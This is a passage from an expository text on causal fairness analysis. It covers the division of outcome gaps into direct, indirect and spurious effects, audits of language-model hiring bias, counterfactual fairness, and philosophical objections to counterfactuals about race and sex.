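### Software that divides the gap

Newer software makes these calculations easier. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* presents a Python package from Amazon that divides a gap in predictions into direct, indirect and confounded parts. On the Adult dataset, women are 20.3 percentage points less likely than men to be predicted to have a high income, and 16.5 of those points are direct. On COMPAS, Black defendants are 32.6 points more likely to be predicted to be high risk. The package attributes 15.4 points to the direct effect, 7.1 to mediators and 10.1 to confounders. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) describes a tool that also uses a language model to write a report. On Adult, it finds a gap of about 19 points, of which about 16 are direct.

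The similar results for Adult do not confirm that employers discriminate to this extent, because Mahajan's mediators are education and occupation, so a difference in pay that arises from working hours would count as direct. Both sets of results in the package's analysis also describe models that Mahajan trained, so the COMPAS figures do not describe Northpointe's software.

The package also averages the direct effects in the two directions. For the Berkeley admissions data, it would average the 7.1-point advantage found by treating men as women and the 0.1-point advantage found by treating women as men, giving 3.6 points. An analyst who saw only this average would not know that the direct effect depends on the reference group.

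Mahajan's results for law students also show why the output needs checking. With no confounders in the diagram, Mahajan reports a gap of 0.978 between the predicted grades of white and Black students. Mahajan also reports that changing students' race, along with its effects on their test scores and earlier grades, changes the prediction by an average of only 0.001. Without confounders, the average of the individual changes has to equal the gap between the groups, so at least one of the calculations appears to be wrong. Mahajan instead concludes that fairness can differ between groups and individuals.

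### Audits of language models

Language models are especially easy to query, because anyone can submit the same application under two different names. The results may also matter in court. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which mentions the ruling, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, they invented four pairs of applicants. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a telephone interview.

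GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, produced a yes decision for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. Among the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex differences favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either attribute.

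These gaps are direct effects only if a name stands for race or sex itself. Yu and colleagues instead count the name as a mediator, so the same influence would be indirect in their analysis. Gao and colleagues average over profiles they invented, so their result is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by the qualifications they chose. To estimate the NDE with White as the reference value, they would have to use the qualifications of actual White applicants. The choice of qualifications could matter if a model treats beginners differently from experienced workers, as the employer in the scoring example does.

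In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same, but the male and female versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording. For example, a man might be described as "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman as "empathetic" and a "people manager". Five models estimated a salary for each version, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version.

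This comparison changes the wording along with the name. If sex influences how applicants describe themselves, the wording is a mediator, and the comparison includes an indirect effect as well as the direct one. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran a further experiment with four of the models and 300 résumés, also pairing male names with female wording and female names with male wording. The table shows the results for the ordinary recruiter, as percentages of the average salary estimate for the original female versions.

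| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 (not significant) | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

The first column is the closest to a direct effect of sex, with qualifications and wording held fixed. For GPT-4o-mini, all of the male advantage came from wording. When the models played the senior expert, the name, title and pronouns made a significant difference only for Llama, but male wording still raised the estimate in every model. As in the study by Gao and colleagues, the average is over a chosen collection of résumés, not over men's actual qualifications.

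*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) compares models' answers with the real world instead of with a standard of equal treatment. It uses three US surveys, on drug use, health and income, and ten models with downloadable weights. In the first stage, the model receives real people's records, including their mediators, and generates only the outcome. In the second, it also generates the mediators, and in the third, the entire record. At each stage, Plečko estimates the direct effect and compares it with the direct effect in the survey.

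In the drug survey, the direct effect of belonging to a minority on monthly marijuana use was −3.8 percentage points, after accounting for age, sex, education and income. When Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote short stories that supplied each person's education, income and marijuana use, the direct effect was +4.3 points. This shows a false stereotype in how the model describes the world, but not how the model would decide about a job or a loan. An accurate model could also discriminate, by using a real difference between groups against an individual. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) also applies the definitions of direct, indirect and confounded effects to generated text.

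Small changes in an audit's design can alter its results as much as the effects it is meant to measure. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran ran 36 preplanned comparisons using job applications, loan applications and medical triage cases that differed only by name. None of the differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Asking the model to rate applicants rather than rank them changed the results about as much as the demographic differences did.

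A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave the two names different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, although its average gap was only 3 points. Some of these changes may be reactions to particular names, which the researchers could have tested by also comparing two White names or two Black names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found a similar instability in nearly a million summaries of 1,073 invented résumés. Changing the name altered how favourably the models described the same facts, and the differences carried over into hiring judgments, but no group consistently gained or lost.

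## Direct effects for groups and individuals

In these audits, decisions that changed in opposite directions left only small average gaps. The average gap can also be small when an employer consistently favours men in one group and women in another. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a startup whose preference for men or women depends on the applicant's age. The table gives its hiring rates, averaged over applicants with and without doctorates. In this example, sex has no effect on who gets a doctorate.

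| Applicant's age | Hiring rate if treated as a man | Hiring rate if treated as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 25% | 5% |
| Older | 5% | 25% |

Half of all applicants are younger. Treating everyone as a woman instead of as a man would lower the rate by 20 percentage points in one age group and raise it by 20 in the other, so the NDE is zero. Berkeley's departments were a real example, since the advantages and disadvantages of the women who applied almost cancelled out.

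The company's overall hiring rates do not reveal the discrimination either. About 59% of the women are younger and about 59% of the men are older, so the company hires 13.2% of each sex. But it would hire 16.8% of the women if it judged them as men, and the same share of the men if it judged them as women, because most applicants of each sex belong to the age group in which the company penalises that sex.

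### Does the decision use X?

Plečko and Bareinboim's structural direct criterion tests whether X is an input to fY, the function that determines the decision. Anyone who could read the startup's hiring rule would see that it uses sex. Outsiders have to infer this from measured effects, so Plečko and Bareinboim ask which measures are "admissible", meaning always zero when X is not an input.

The NDE is admissible because switching X in fY changes nothing if fY does not contain X. A nonzero NDE therefore proves that the decision uses X, and so is not free of direct discrimination in this sense. The NDE can also be zero when the decision does use X, because effects may cancel, as they do at the startup. An estimate of the NDE is weaker evidence than the NDE itself, since hidden confounding can make the estimate nonzero when the decision does not use X.

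The raw gap between two groups is not an admissible measure of direct discrimination, because it can exist when there is none. Plečko and Bareinboim compare two imaginary universities that both admit men 14 percentage points more often than women. One ignores sex but admits applicants to science departments 70 points more often than other applicants, and 70% of men apply to those departments compared with 50% of women. The other ignores departments and admits men 14 points more often than women. A court could not tell the universities apart from their overall admission rates, but it could from the rates for men and women in each department.

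### From the population to one person

Averaging over narrower groups leaves less room for opposite effects to cancel. Plečko and Bareinboim call one measure more powerful than another if the second must be zero whenever the first is zero for every group it covers. They order measures by increasing power, from averages over the whole population to effects for a single person.

| Average taken over | Effect at the startup of treating people as women instead of men | What an investigator needs |
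|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | Records and the assumptions of the standard fairness model |
| One sex | +3.6 points for men, −3.6 for women | The same |
| People with the same covariates | −20 points if younger, +20 if older | The same |
| People who also share a mediator value or a decision | Depends on the group | Usually, knowledge of how outcomes under x0 and x1 go together in the same people |
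| One person | Depends on the person | The equations and that person's background factors |

The "standard fairness model" in the table allows both X and C to affect M and Y. It also allows an unexplained association between X and C, such as the one between sex and age at the startup. It rules out any other hidden confounding and treats the remaining background factors as independent, so it includes the cross-world assumption. Under this model, effects for people with the same covariates are more powerful than effects for each sex. Without it, neither kind is necessarily more powerful.

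The fourth step is harder because a decision reveals something about the person who received it. Suppose an employer hires 20 of 100 women and would have hired 40 of them had they been men. Then between 20 and 40 of the 80 rejected women (25% to 50%) would have got the job had they been men. A rejected woman would most like to know the exact share, which depends on how many of the 20 hired women are among the 40.

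Plečko and Bareinboim's theorem states that, apart from trivial cases, data cannot identify effects for groups that share a mediator value or a decision. This is too sweeping for direct effects. A man's recorded qualifications are already M(x0), so among men with qualifications m and covariates c, the direct effect is

E[Y | x1, m, c] − E[Y | x0, m, c]

Employers' records contain both of these averages. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, which has a similar exception, a second startup gives men a 10-point advantage unless they are highly educated. The average direct effect is about 9 points, but it is zero among highly educated applicants. The company can truthfully say that it does not discriminate against highly educated women, but that is no defence against a claim by less educated women.

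The natural direct effect can be zero for every individual even though fY contains X. This would happen if every applicant were like applicant 3 in the earlier table, who would have been unqualified even as a man.

### Dividing the observed disparity

Litigants usually start with the gap in the records, E[Y | x1] − E[Y | x0]. Part of this gap may come from covariates that differ between the groups without being effects of X. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, define an effect for each source of the gap:

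- The counterfactual direct effect is DE(x0 → x1 | x) = E[Y(x1, M(x0)) | x] − E[Y(x0) | x].
- The counterfactual indirect effect is IE(x0 → x1 | x) = E[Y(x0, M(x1)) | x] − E[Y(x0) | x].
- The counterfactual spurious effect is SE(x0 → x1) = E[Y(x0) | x1] − E[Y | x0].

The direct and indirect effects are the natural ones restricted to people who actually have X = x. The spurious effect compares two groups of people under the same value of X. In the hiring example, it is how much hiring would differ between the women and the men if the women had been men, so only differences in covariates and other background factors can produce it.

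The decomposition takes two steps. First add and subtract E[Y(x0) | x1], the rate at which the employer would have hired the women if they had been men:

E[Y | x1] − E[Y | x0] = {E[Y(x0) | x1] − E[Y | x0]} + {E[Y | x1] − E[Y(x0) | x1]}

The first pair of braces contains the spurious effect. In the second, add and subtract E[Y(x0, M(x1)) | x1], the rate for women who keep their own qualifications but whom the employer treats as men:

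E[Y | x1] − E[Y(x0) | x1] = {E[Y(x0, M(x1)) | x1] − E[Y(x0) | x1]} − {E[Y(x0, M(x1)) | x1] − E[Y | x1]}

These are the indirect effect and the direct effect of the reverse change, both among women. The result is what Zhang and Bareinboim call the causal explanation formula:

E[Y | x1] − E[Y | x0] = SE(x0 → x1) + IE(x0 → x1 | x1) − DE(x1 → x0 | x1)

The last term is what women would gain if the employer judged them as men with the qualifications they have, which is the comparison a woman's lawsuit calls for. At the first startup, it is 3.6 points. The spurious effect is also 3.6 points, because women are more often young and the company prefers young applicants when it judges people as men. There is no indirect effect, so the gap is 3.6 + 0 − 3.6 = 0.

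A second version of the formula starts from the men:

E[Y | x1] − E[Y | x0] = DE(x0 → x1 | x0) − SE(x1 → x0) − IE(x1 → x0 | x0)

Both versions follow from the definitions alone, so they hold for any form of the equations. In a linear model, the gap is the sum of the three effects.

Computing the effects from records requires the assumptions of the standard fairness model. Under them,

DE(x0 → x1 | x) = Σc Σm {E[Y | x1, m, c] − E[Y | x0, m, c]} P(m | x0, c) P(c | x)

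IE(x0 → x1 | x) = Σc Σm E[Y | x0, m, c] {P(m | x1, c) − P(m | x0, c)} P(c | x)

SE(x0 → x1) = Σc Σm E[Y | x0, m, c] P(m | x0, c) {P(c | x1) − P(c | x0)}

The formula for DE differs from the mediation formula only in its last factor, which is the distribution of the covariates within one group instead of the whole population.

### Three simulations

Zhang and Bareinboim's first simulation concerns a lawsuit over religious discrimination. X is belief, with x0 for non-believers and x1 for believers, C is education, and M is how far an applicant lives from religious institutions. The company hires exactly the applicants with higher education. In the simulation, education makes people less religious, and believers live closer to religious institutions. With 5,000 simulated records, the gap in hiring rates is −1. They report that all of it is spurious and that the direct and indirect effects are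 zero. The total effect and the NDE are also close to zero, so neither explains why the company hires no believers.

However, these records could not support that conclusion in a real case. A gap of −1 means that the company hires every non-believer and no believer. Since it hires everyone with higher education and nobody else, all the non-believers must have higher education and none of the believers can. Positivity therefore fails completely. The formula for the direct effect uses the hiring rate of educated believers, and the formula for the spurious effect uses that of uneducated non-believers, but neither group exists. A company that ignored education and refused to hire believers would have identical records, and its gap would be entirely direct. If the reported −1 is rounded, all the evidence would have to come from the few applicants who broke the pattern.

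The second simulation allows hidden confounding. The gap is only 0.0088, but the direct effect is −0.8106 and the indirect effect is −0.7965. Unlike the effects on younger and older applicants, these have the same sign, so they do not offset each other. Changing X in the decision lowers the average outcome by about 0.8, and so does changing the mediators, but changing both leaves it almost unchanged. An employer would produce this pattern by favouring applicants whose other characteristics are typical of their own group.

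To estimate these effects despite the confounding, Zhang and Bareinboim simulated an experiment that records each person's natural value of X and then assigns X at random. Nobody can randomly assign a person's sex, but an auditor who knows applicants' real sex could randomise the sex stated on their applications.

In the third simulation, the decision is positive when a weighted sum of X, M, C and random noise passes a threshold. At the middle threshold, the gap is 0.3520.

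| Source of the gap | Contribution | Reported gap after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 0.2311 | 0.1209 |
| Indirect | 0.0462 | 0.3057 |
| Direct | 0.0747 | 0.2773 |

The article's printed sum lists 0.0462 first, where the spurious effect belongs, and 0.2311 second. This order is wrong, because in the policy results removing the spurious source reduces the gap by 0.2311. The spurious effect is the largest contribution at every threshold examined, so the article concludes that removing it is the best policy.

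They calculate each policy's result by deleting a term from the formula. This is exact for the direct source if the new policy judges everyone as having x0, and for the spurious source if it gives the x0 group the covariates of the x1 group. It is not generally exact for the indirect source, because if everyone had the mediators they would have under x0, the remaining direct effect would be at M(x0), but the formula contains the direct effect at M(x1). These effects can differ in a threshold model, so 0.3057 may be only an approximation.

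Zhang and Bareinboim also use the formula to interpret the US requirement that affirmative action be "narrowly tailored". If spurious and indirect effects disadvantage one group, a direct preference for that group is narrowly tailored by their definition as long as it is no larger than the disadvantage. Under the structural criterion, the preference would still be direct discrimination.

### Blocking every causal path

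The possibility of cancellation is one reason for requiring fairness to each individual. Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, object that a constraint on an average effect would permit strong discrimination against half the population and in favour of the other half. They call a decision counterfactually fair if, for everyone with recorded values x, m and c,

P(Y(x0) = y | x, m, c) = P(Y(x1) = y | x, m, c)

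The mediators change with X on both sides of this equation, so the criterion covers every causal path from X to the decision. A decision satisfies the criterion if it uses only variables that X does not affect, which can include background factors that the investigator infers from the records.

Suppose a construction company scores applicants on their years of experience (M) and a strength test (L). X is 0 for men and 1 for women, and the equations are

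M = 8 − 2X + UM

L = 50 − 5X + 2M + UL

Y = −4X + 3M + L

A woman has seven years' experience and a test result of 60. The equations imply that her UM and UL are both 1. As a man, she would therefore have had nine years' experience and a test result of 69. The table shows her score with the influence of sex removed along different paths.

| Paths removed | Experience used | Test result used | Her score | Direct effect of sex on the new score |
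|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 60 | 77 | −4 |
| The direct path | 7 | 60 | 81 | 0 |
| The direct path and all paths through experience | 9 | 64 | 91 | +10 |
| All paths | 9 | 69 | 96 | +15 |

The last row satisfies counterfactual fairness, because 96 is what she would have scored as a man. But a man with her actual record, seven years and a result of 60, would score 81. An auditor who changed the sex in her record would find a direct effect of 15 points in favour of women, and the man might complain of direct discrimination. To eliminate the total effect, the company has to use sex to compensate for the indirect effects.

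Counterfactual fairness can also overlook direct discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company where women perform one point better than men, but an executive's bias takes one point off their pay:

M = X + UM

Y = −X + M + UY

Every woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so the pay is counterfactually fair. But she should have earned more for her better work, and the NDE of −1 shows this bias.

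Data also cannot establish whether the criterion holds. Suppose the equation for performance were instead M = X − UM for women and M = UM for men. If UM is symmetric around zero, the records would look the same. But a man who performed unusually well would have performed unusually badly as a woman, and his pay would have differed by −2UM. Pay would no longer be counterfactually fair, yet the NDE would still be −1.

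Kusner and colleagues accept that such equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable. They describe three levels of assumptions:

1. Use only recorded variables that X does not affect.
2. Assume that an unrecorded trait, such as knowledge, influences the records, and estimate it.
3. Assume that each variable equals a function of its causes plus an error term, and use the error terms.

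They tried these approaches on 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex affect all the recorded variables, so they had no recorded variables to use at the first level. The typical prediction error was 0.929 at the second level and 0.918 at the third, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. The fair predictions were therefore only slightly less accurate, but their fairness depends on the assumed equations.

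Some researchers doubt that counterfactual fairness adds much to demographic parity, the requirement that groups receive positive decisions at equal rates. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial change. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

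Earlier examples show that counterfactual fairness and parity can each hold without the other. The company that hires on education is counterfactually fair, because belief does not affect education, but it hires no believers. The first startup hires men and women at equal rates but is not counterfactually fair. Counterfactual fairness does imply parity if X has no association with the covariates or background factors. Kusner and colleagues think that the causes of a protected attribute should usually count as protected too, which would forbid the company in the religious example from hiring on education.

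### Correcting only the unfair paths

In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) consider removing the whole effect of X too strict in cases such as Berkeley's, where they regard the influence of sex through choice of department as fair. They require only that the decision for each individual stay the same when X changes along the unfair paths. Like Nabi and Shpitser, they leave the choice of those paths to the investigator.

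The third row of the construction table follows their method. If women have less experience because earlier employers denied them opportunities, the direct path and the paths through experience are unfair. Differences in strength that do not come from experience can still count, because the work requires strength. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the woman's background factors, UM = 1 and UL = 1, from her record.
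2. Recalculate her experience without the unfair effect of sex, giving 8 + 1 = 9 years.
3. Recalculate her test result with nine years' experience but the direct effect of sex on strength left in, giving 50 − 5 + 18 + 1 = 64.

Her score is then 3 × 9 + 64 = 91. Nabi and Shpitser's 2018 method would have averaged over experience and test results, giving every woman the same score. Chiappa and Gillam's correction preserves the differences between individual women, so a woman still benefits from having unusually high experience for her sex.

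This advantage depends on having the right equations. If sex affects experience in a way that the model omits, part of that effect ends up in the estimated UM, and the correction puts it back into the score. Chiappa and Gillam show this with data in which X and C have a joint nonlinear effect on M that their linear model lacks. To fix this, they add an unrecorded variable to the equation for M and train the model so that this variable has little association with X. That can remove a visible difference between the groups, but as the pay example shows, two models can fit the same records and still give different estimates of what a particular woman would have achieved as a man.

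## Objections to changing race or sex while holding all else fixed

An estimate of what a woman would have achieved as a man makes sense only if that question has an answer. Some statisticians deny that it does, because nobody can change a person's sex or race. Some philosophers and legal scholars object that the question rests on a mistaken idea of what sex and race are. Other critics accept the question but deny that a direct effect of zero clears the decision-maker of discrimination.

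One test case is a well-known experiment that the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with almost 5,000 invented résumés, each with a randomly chosen name that sounded either White, such as Emily or Greg, or Black, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) note in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that White names received about 50% more callbacks and that a better résumé raised the callback rate more for White names than for Black names.

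Because the names were assigned to the résumés at random, they must have caused the gap of 3.2 percentage points, apart from sampling error, but it is less clear that race caused it.

### Causes that nobody can manipulate

The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin held that there is "no causation without manipulation". Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, sets out their case, which has three premises and a conclusion:

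1. The effect of a treatment is the difference between the outcomes that the same person would have with and without it.
2. A treatment must therefore be something that the same person could either receive or not receive.
3. Nobody could receive a different race or sex just before a hiring decision and otherwise stay the same, because race and sex have shaped schooling, speech and much else since birth.
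4. Race and sex therefore have no effects in this sense.

If the argument is sound, Y(x1, M(x0)) is meaningless when X is race or sex, and no data or assumptions could identify it.

Pearl rejects the second premise. He and others argue that something can be a cause even if people cannot manipulate it (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann 2020, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*). In a structural model, setting X to x1 only requires replacing X with x1 in the equations. The economist James Heckman similarly replied that Holland had confused the empirical problem of measuring an effect with the theoretical problem of defining it.

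This reply shows that the effect is defined within the model, but not what change in the world the symbol x1 stands for. Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, argues that there are often too many possible interventions. One could alter a fetus's genes, an adult's appearance or an employer's beliefs, and each change might have a different effect. When people ask whether a company discriminated in rejecting a candidate last week, they are not asking what would have happened if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race. In that case, she would probably never have applied for the job.

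The natural direct effect removes some, but not all, of this ambiguity by keeping qualifications at M(x0) however X is changed. If M omits applicants' accents, the direct effect of changing an applicant's race from birth would include the employer's reaction to a new accent, while the direct effect of changing the race stated on the application form would not. The two interventions have the same direct effect only if M includes everything about the applicant that race has shaped and the employer notices.

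In 2011 Rubin himself and James Greiner proposed a way around the objection, which was to study the attribute as the decision-maker perceives it. The employer then receives the treatment, instead of the applicant, when the employer first perceives the applicant's race. An experimenter can manipulate that perception by changing a name or a photograph.

The perception of the applicant's race comes too late to affect their qualifications, so its direct effect equals its total effect, and cross-world independence is unnecessary.

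The moment of perception then determines which variables an investigator may adjust for. Kohler-Hausmann describes a lawsuit over policing in Alamance County, North Carolina, in which an expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate how being Latino affected what happened after a stop. The judge thought the drivers were not comparable, partly because the analysis did not account for factors such as their attitude towards the officer. On Greiner and Rubin's approach, adjusting for attitude could hide discrimination, because the officer had already seen the driver. Perceiving the driver's ethnicity could have affected how the officer behaved, how the driver responded and what the officer wrote down.

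Perceived race cannot replace race everywhere in the diagram. Weinberger points out that the current employer's perception had nothing to do with the schooling an applicant received years ago, so estimating the indirect effect still requires a variable for race itself. Some decisions also lack a moment of first perception. When police commanders choose which neighbourhoods to patrol, they already know who lives there, so Kohler-Hausmann concludes that the method can never apply to such decisions. Greiner and Rubin's answer therefore works best for a single decision about a stranger, which is what Bertrand and Mullainathan studied.

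### Are the mediators part of the attribute?

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the dispute about manipulation misses the real problem, since Eddie Murphy managed it with make-up. In a 1984 comedy sketch he went about New York as a White man, and a shopkeeper gave him a free newspaper. Her objection, which she developed further with the philosopher Lily Hu, concerns what race and sex are:

1. Changing X while holding M fixed makes sense only if X and M are separate things, so that either could change while the other stayed as it was. Causal modellers call this requirement modularity.
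2. Race and sex are social categories, and the social facts that appear in M, such as who studies what and who lives where, help to constitute them.
3. Nothing is separate from what constitutes it.
4. The phrase "everything else the same" therefore fails to describe a person who differs only in race or sex.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the second premise with religion. The doctrine of the Pope's infallibility is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, even though individual Catholics may reject it. If the Church abandoned the doctrine, being Catholic would mean something different and might have different consequences. A diagram with an arrow from being Catholic to believing in the Pope's infallibility would wrongly treat the belief as separate from Catholicism.

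They say the same of sex and the choice of department at Berkeley. Because "math is a male-y thing", as they put it, being a woman would not mean quite the same to an admissions committee if women applied to mathematics as often as men did. They criticize the natural direct effect by name, and ask why admission rates in an altered world should tell us whether admissions are discriminatory in ours. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, applies the objection to the sentence from the Carson ruling on which Pearl based his definition. The objection also applies to path-specific effects, which, as Phenomenal World (2019) observes, still switch race between Black and White at the top of a diagram.

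One answer is that the natural direct effect averages over changes to one applicant at a time, so it does not require an altered society. If one woman writes "male" on her form, mathematics remains a mostly male subject and the committee's associations stay as they were. Kohler-Hausmann's worry would apply to large-scale changes. For example, Mossé and colleagues report her point that an experimenter who flooded a city with résumés from applicants called Jamal might alter what employers there associate with the name.

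Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend their second premise by comparing sex with earlobe shape. A committee that rejected applicants with attached earlobes would be irrational or unkind, but few people would call this discrimination in the sense that matters to the law. Sex is different because it affects how people fare throughout society. They conclude that a direct effect of sex is objectionable because of the same facts that a causal diagram treats as separate consequences of sex.

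The comparison explains why the law prohibits discrimination based on sex but not earlobes. It is weaker evidence that those facts are parts of sex, since a history of mistreatment could make an attribute morally important without that history being part of the attribute. Weinberger similarly criticizes Kohler-Hausmann for confusing what makes discrimination wrong with how to detect it.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

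People who reject the constitutive view must still decide what "everything else" includes. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (US Supreme Court, 2020), an employer had dismissed a man for being gay. Suppose an employer dismisses all employees attracted to their own sex and keeps the rest. An investigator could record an employee's orientation in two ways.

| What M records | Value held fixed | The employee with his sex changed | Result |
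|---|---|---|---|
| The sex he is attracted to | Men | A woman attracted to men | She keeps her job, so sex has a direct effect |
| Whether he is attracted to his own sex | Yes | A woman attracted to women | She loses her job too, so sex has no direct effect |

If an employee's sex is known, either version of M can be worked out from the other, so the records contain the same information under both. The court's majority reasoned as in the first row and the dissenters as in the second. No amount of data could settle their disagreement, because it is about which comparison matters.

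If 5% of the men are attracted to men and the rest to women, the first version gives an NDE of 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 for keeping one's job, because most of the men would become women attracted to women, whom this employer would dismiss.

Kohler-Hausmann imagines sending a man and a woman to job interviews in identical skirts. Only the man would be breaking a convention about dress. Weinberger agrees that this would be a poor test for sex discrimination, and that one needs knowledge of society to see why. Mossé and colleagues allow that an investigator might choose the comparison deliberately, to find out how employers treat men who do not conform.

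The same credential can also mean different things depending on the applicant's race. Because of segregation and the neglect of Black schools, an employer may think less of a high-school diploma when a Black applicant holds it. Kohler-Hausmann argues that no choice of school solves this, because a diploma from a mostly White school might prompt other assumptions about a Black applicant, and in many cities few schools are integrated.

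However, a causal model can represent this employer with an interaction term like the one in the earlier scoring model. The discount on a Black applicant's diploma is then part of the direct effect. Mossé and colleagues reply that such a term is legitimate only if race and the diploma are separate variables, which is the point in dispute. Their reply is weaker when X is the name at the top of an application, because anyone can change the name without changing the line about the diploma.

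### What the names conveyed

A name can suggest a family's income, a neighbourhood or the quality of a school, as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for evidence that employers were reacting to social class and found little. A more cautious experimenter could use only Black and White names that employers associate with equally wealthy families.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that matching names for class is less neutral than it looks. In their view, perceiving someone's race often includes forming beliefs about their class or whether they have a criminal record, so matching the names for class removes part of the effect of perceiving race. Leaving the names unmatched keeps that part, but many researchers would then object that class had distorted the result. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that researchers choose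 between these designs according to which applicants they think deserve equal treatment, and seldom admit it.

Both designs are nevertheless well-defined experiments. Matched names measure how employers treat Black applicants who seem as well off as White ones, while unmatched names measure the disadvantage of having a typically Black name, including the effect of anything employers infer from it. If an employer rejected Jamal because his name made him seem poor, that rejection would count only toward the second result.

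Causal modellers and philosophers have offered several accounts of what the experiment changed. In 2016 Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which an experimenter can alter. Weinberger objects that a name stands for race without being part of it, and calls it a signal. Let N be the name, and suppose the employer learns an applicant's race only from N. The direct effect is then

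E[Y(N(x1), M(x0))] − E[Y(N(x0), M(x0))]

Here Y depends on the name and the qualifications. The experimenter gives an applicant a name associated with the other race, while the applicant's race stays the same. Weinberger compares this to labelling a genuine painting as a forgery to find out how much buyers pay for authenticity. Authenticity is valuable only because a community values it, but a painting's authenticity is still different from its label.

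Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. She argues that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of the capes would fail to understand the society. Weinberger agrees, but says that lending a cape to a commoner is still a good way to find out whether people on that pavement treat Royals differently.

Mossé and colleagues doubt that this fully answers the constitutive objection. To keep race separate from M, Weinberger would have to treat schooling, neighbourhood and social position as mere signals too. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, the view Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

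Their own solution is to describe the situation at two levels. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson card both because the card is crimson and because it is red. Nobody can change the card from red to blue without changing its exact shade, but redness is still a cause. One model can include red and blue, and another can include crimson, scarlet and cyan. The two models are consistent if every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on pecking.

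On this account, race relates to names, schooling and ancestry as red relates to its shades. Changing a name from Greg to Jamal is one way of changing race, just as replacing crimson with cyan is one way of changing red to blue. Modularity has to hold within each model, but not between race and the features that constitute it.

The solution works only if different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect on employers. If replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, lowered callbacks by far more than replacing Greg with Jamal, there would be no single effect of race to report. The comparison must also be morally relevant, because a Black applicant with a typical White applicant's résumé may be an unusual person. An investigator might still make the moral judgement that such an applicant deserves the same response as the White one. Mossé and colleagues do not try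 to show that the name experiment meets either condition.

If schooling partly constitutes race, a natural direct effect (NDE) that includes schooling in the mediators M measures only the effect of changes in race that leave schooling the same. With White as the reference value, the NDE also gives every applicant a White applicant's qualifications. In a more unequal society, fewer Black applicants have such qualifications, and if none do, positivity fails in the records.

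| Account | What the experimenters changed | What the gap of 3.2 points measures |
|---|---|---|
| Greiner and Rubin | The employer's perception of race | The effect of perceived race |
| Sen and Wasow | One element of race | The effect of that element |
| Weinberger | A signal of race | The effect of race through its signal |
| Mossé and colleagues | A feature that helps to constitute race | The effect of race, if other such changes would have similar effects |
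| Kohler-Hausmann | The race signalled by a set of formal credentials | Unequal treatment of people who ought to be treated alike |

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such experiments can reveal discrimination but denies that they do so by isolating an effect of race. In her view, the result is persuasive because most people already believe that applicants with these credentials deserve the same response, whatever their race.

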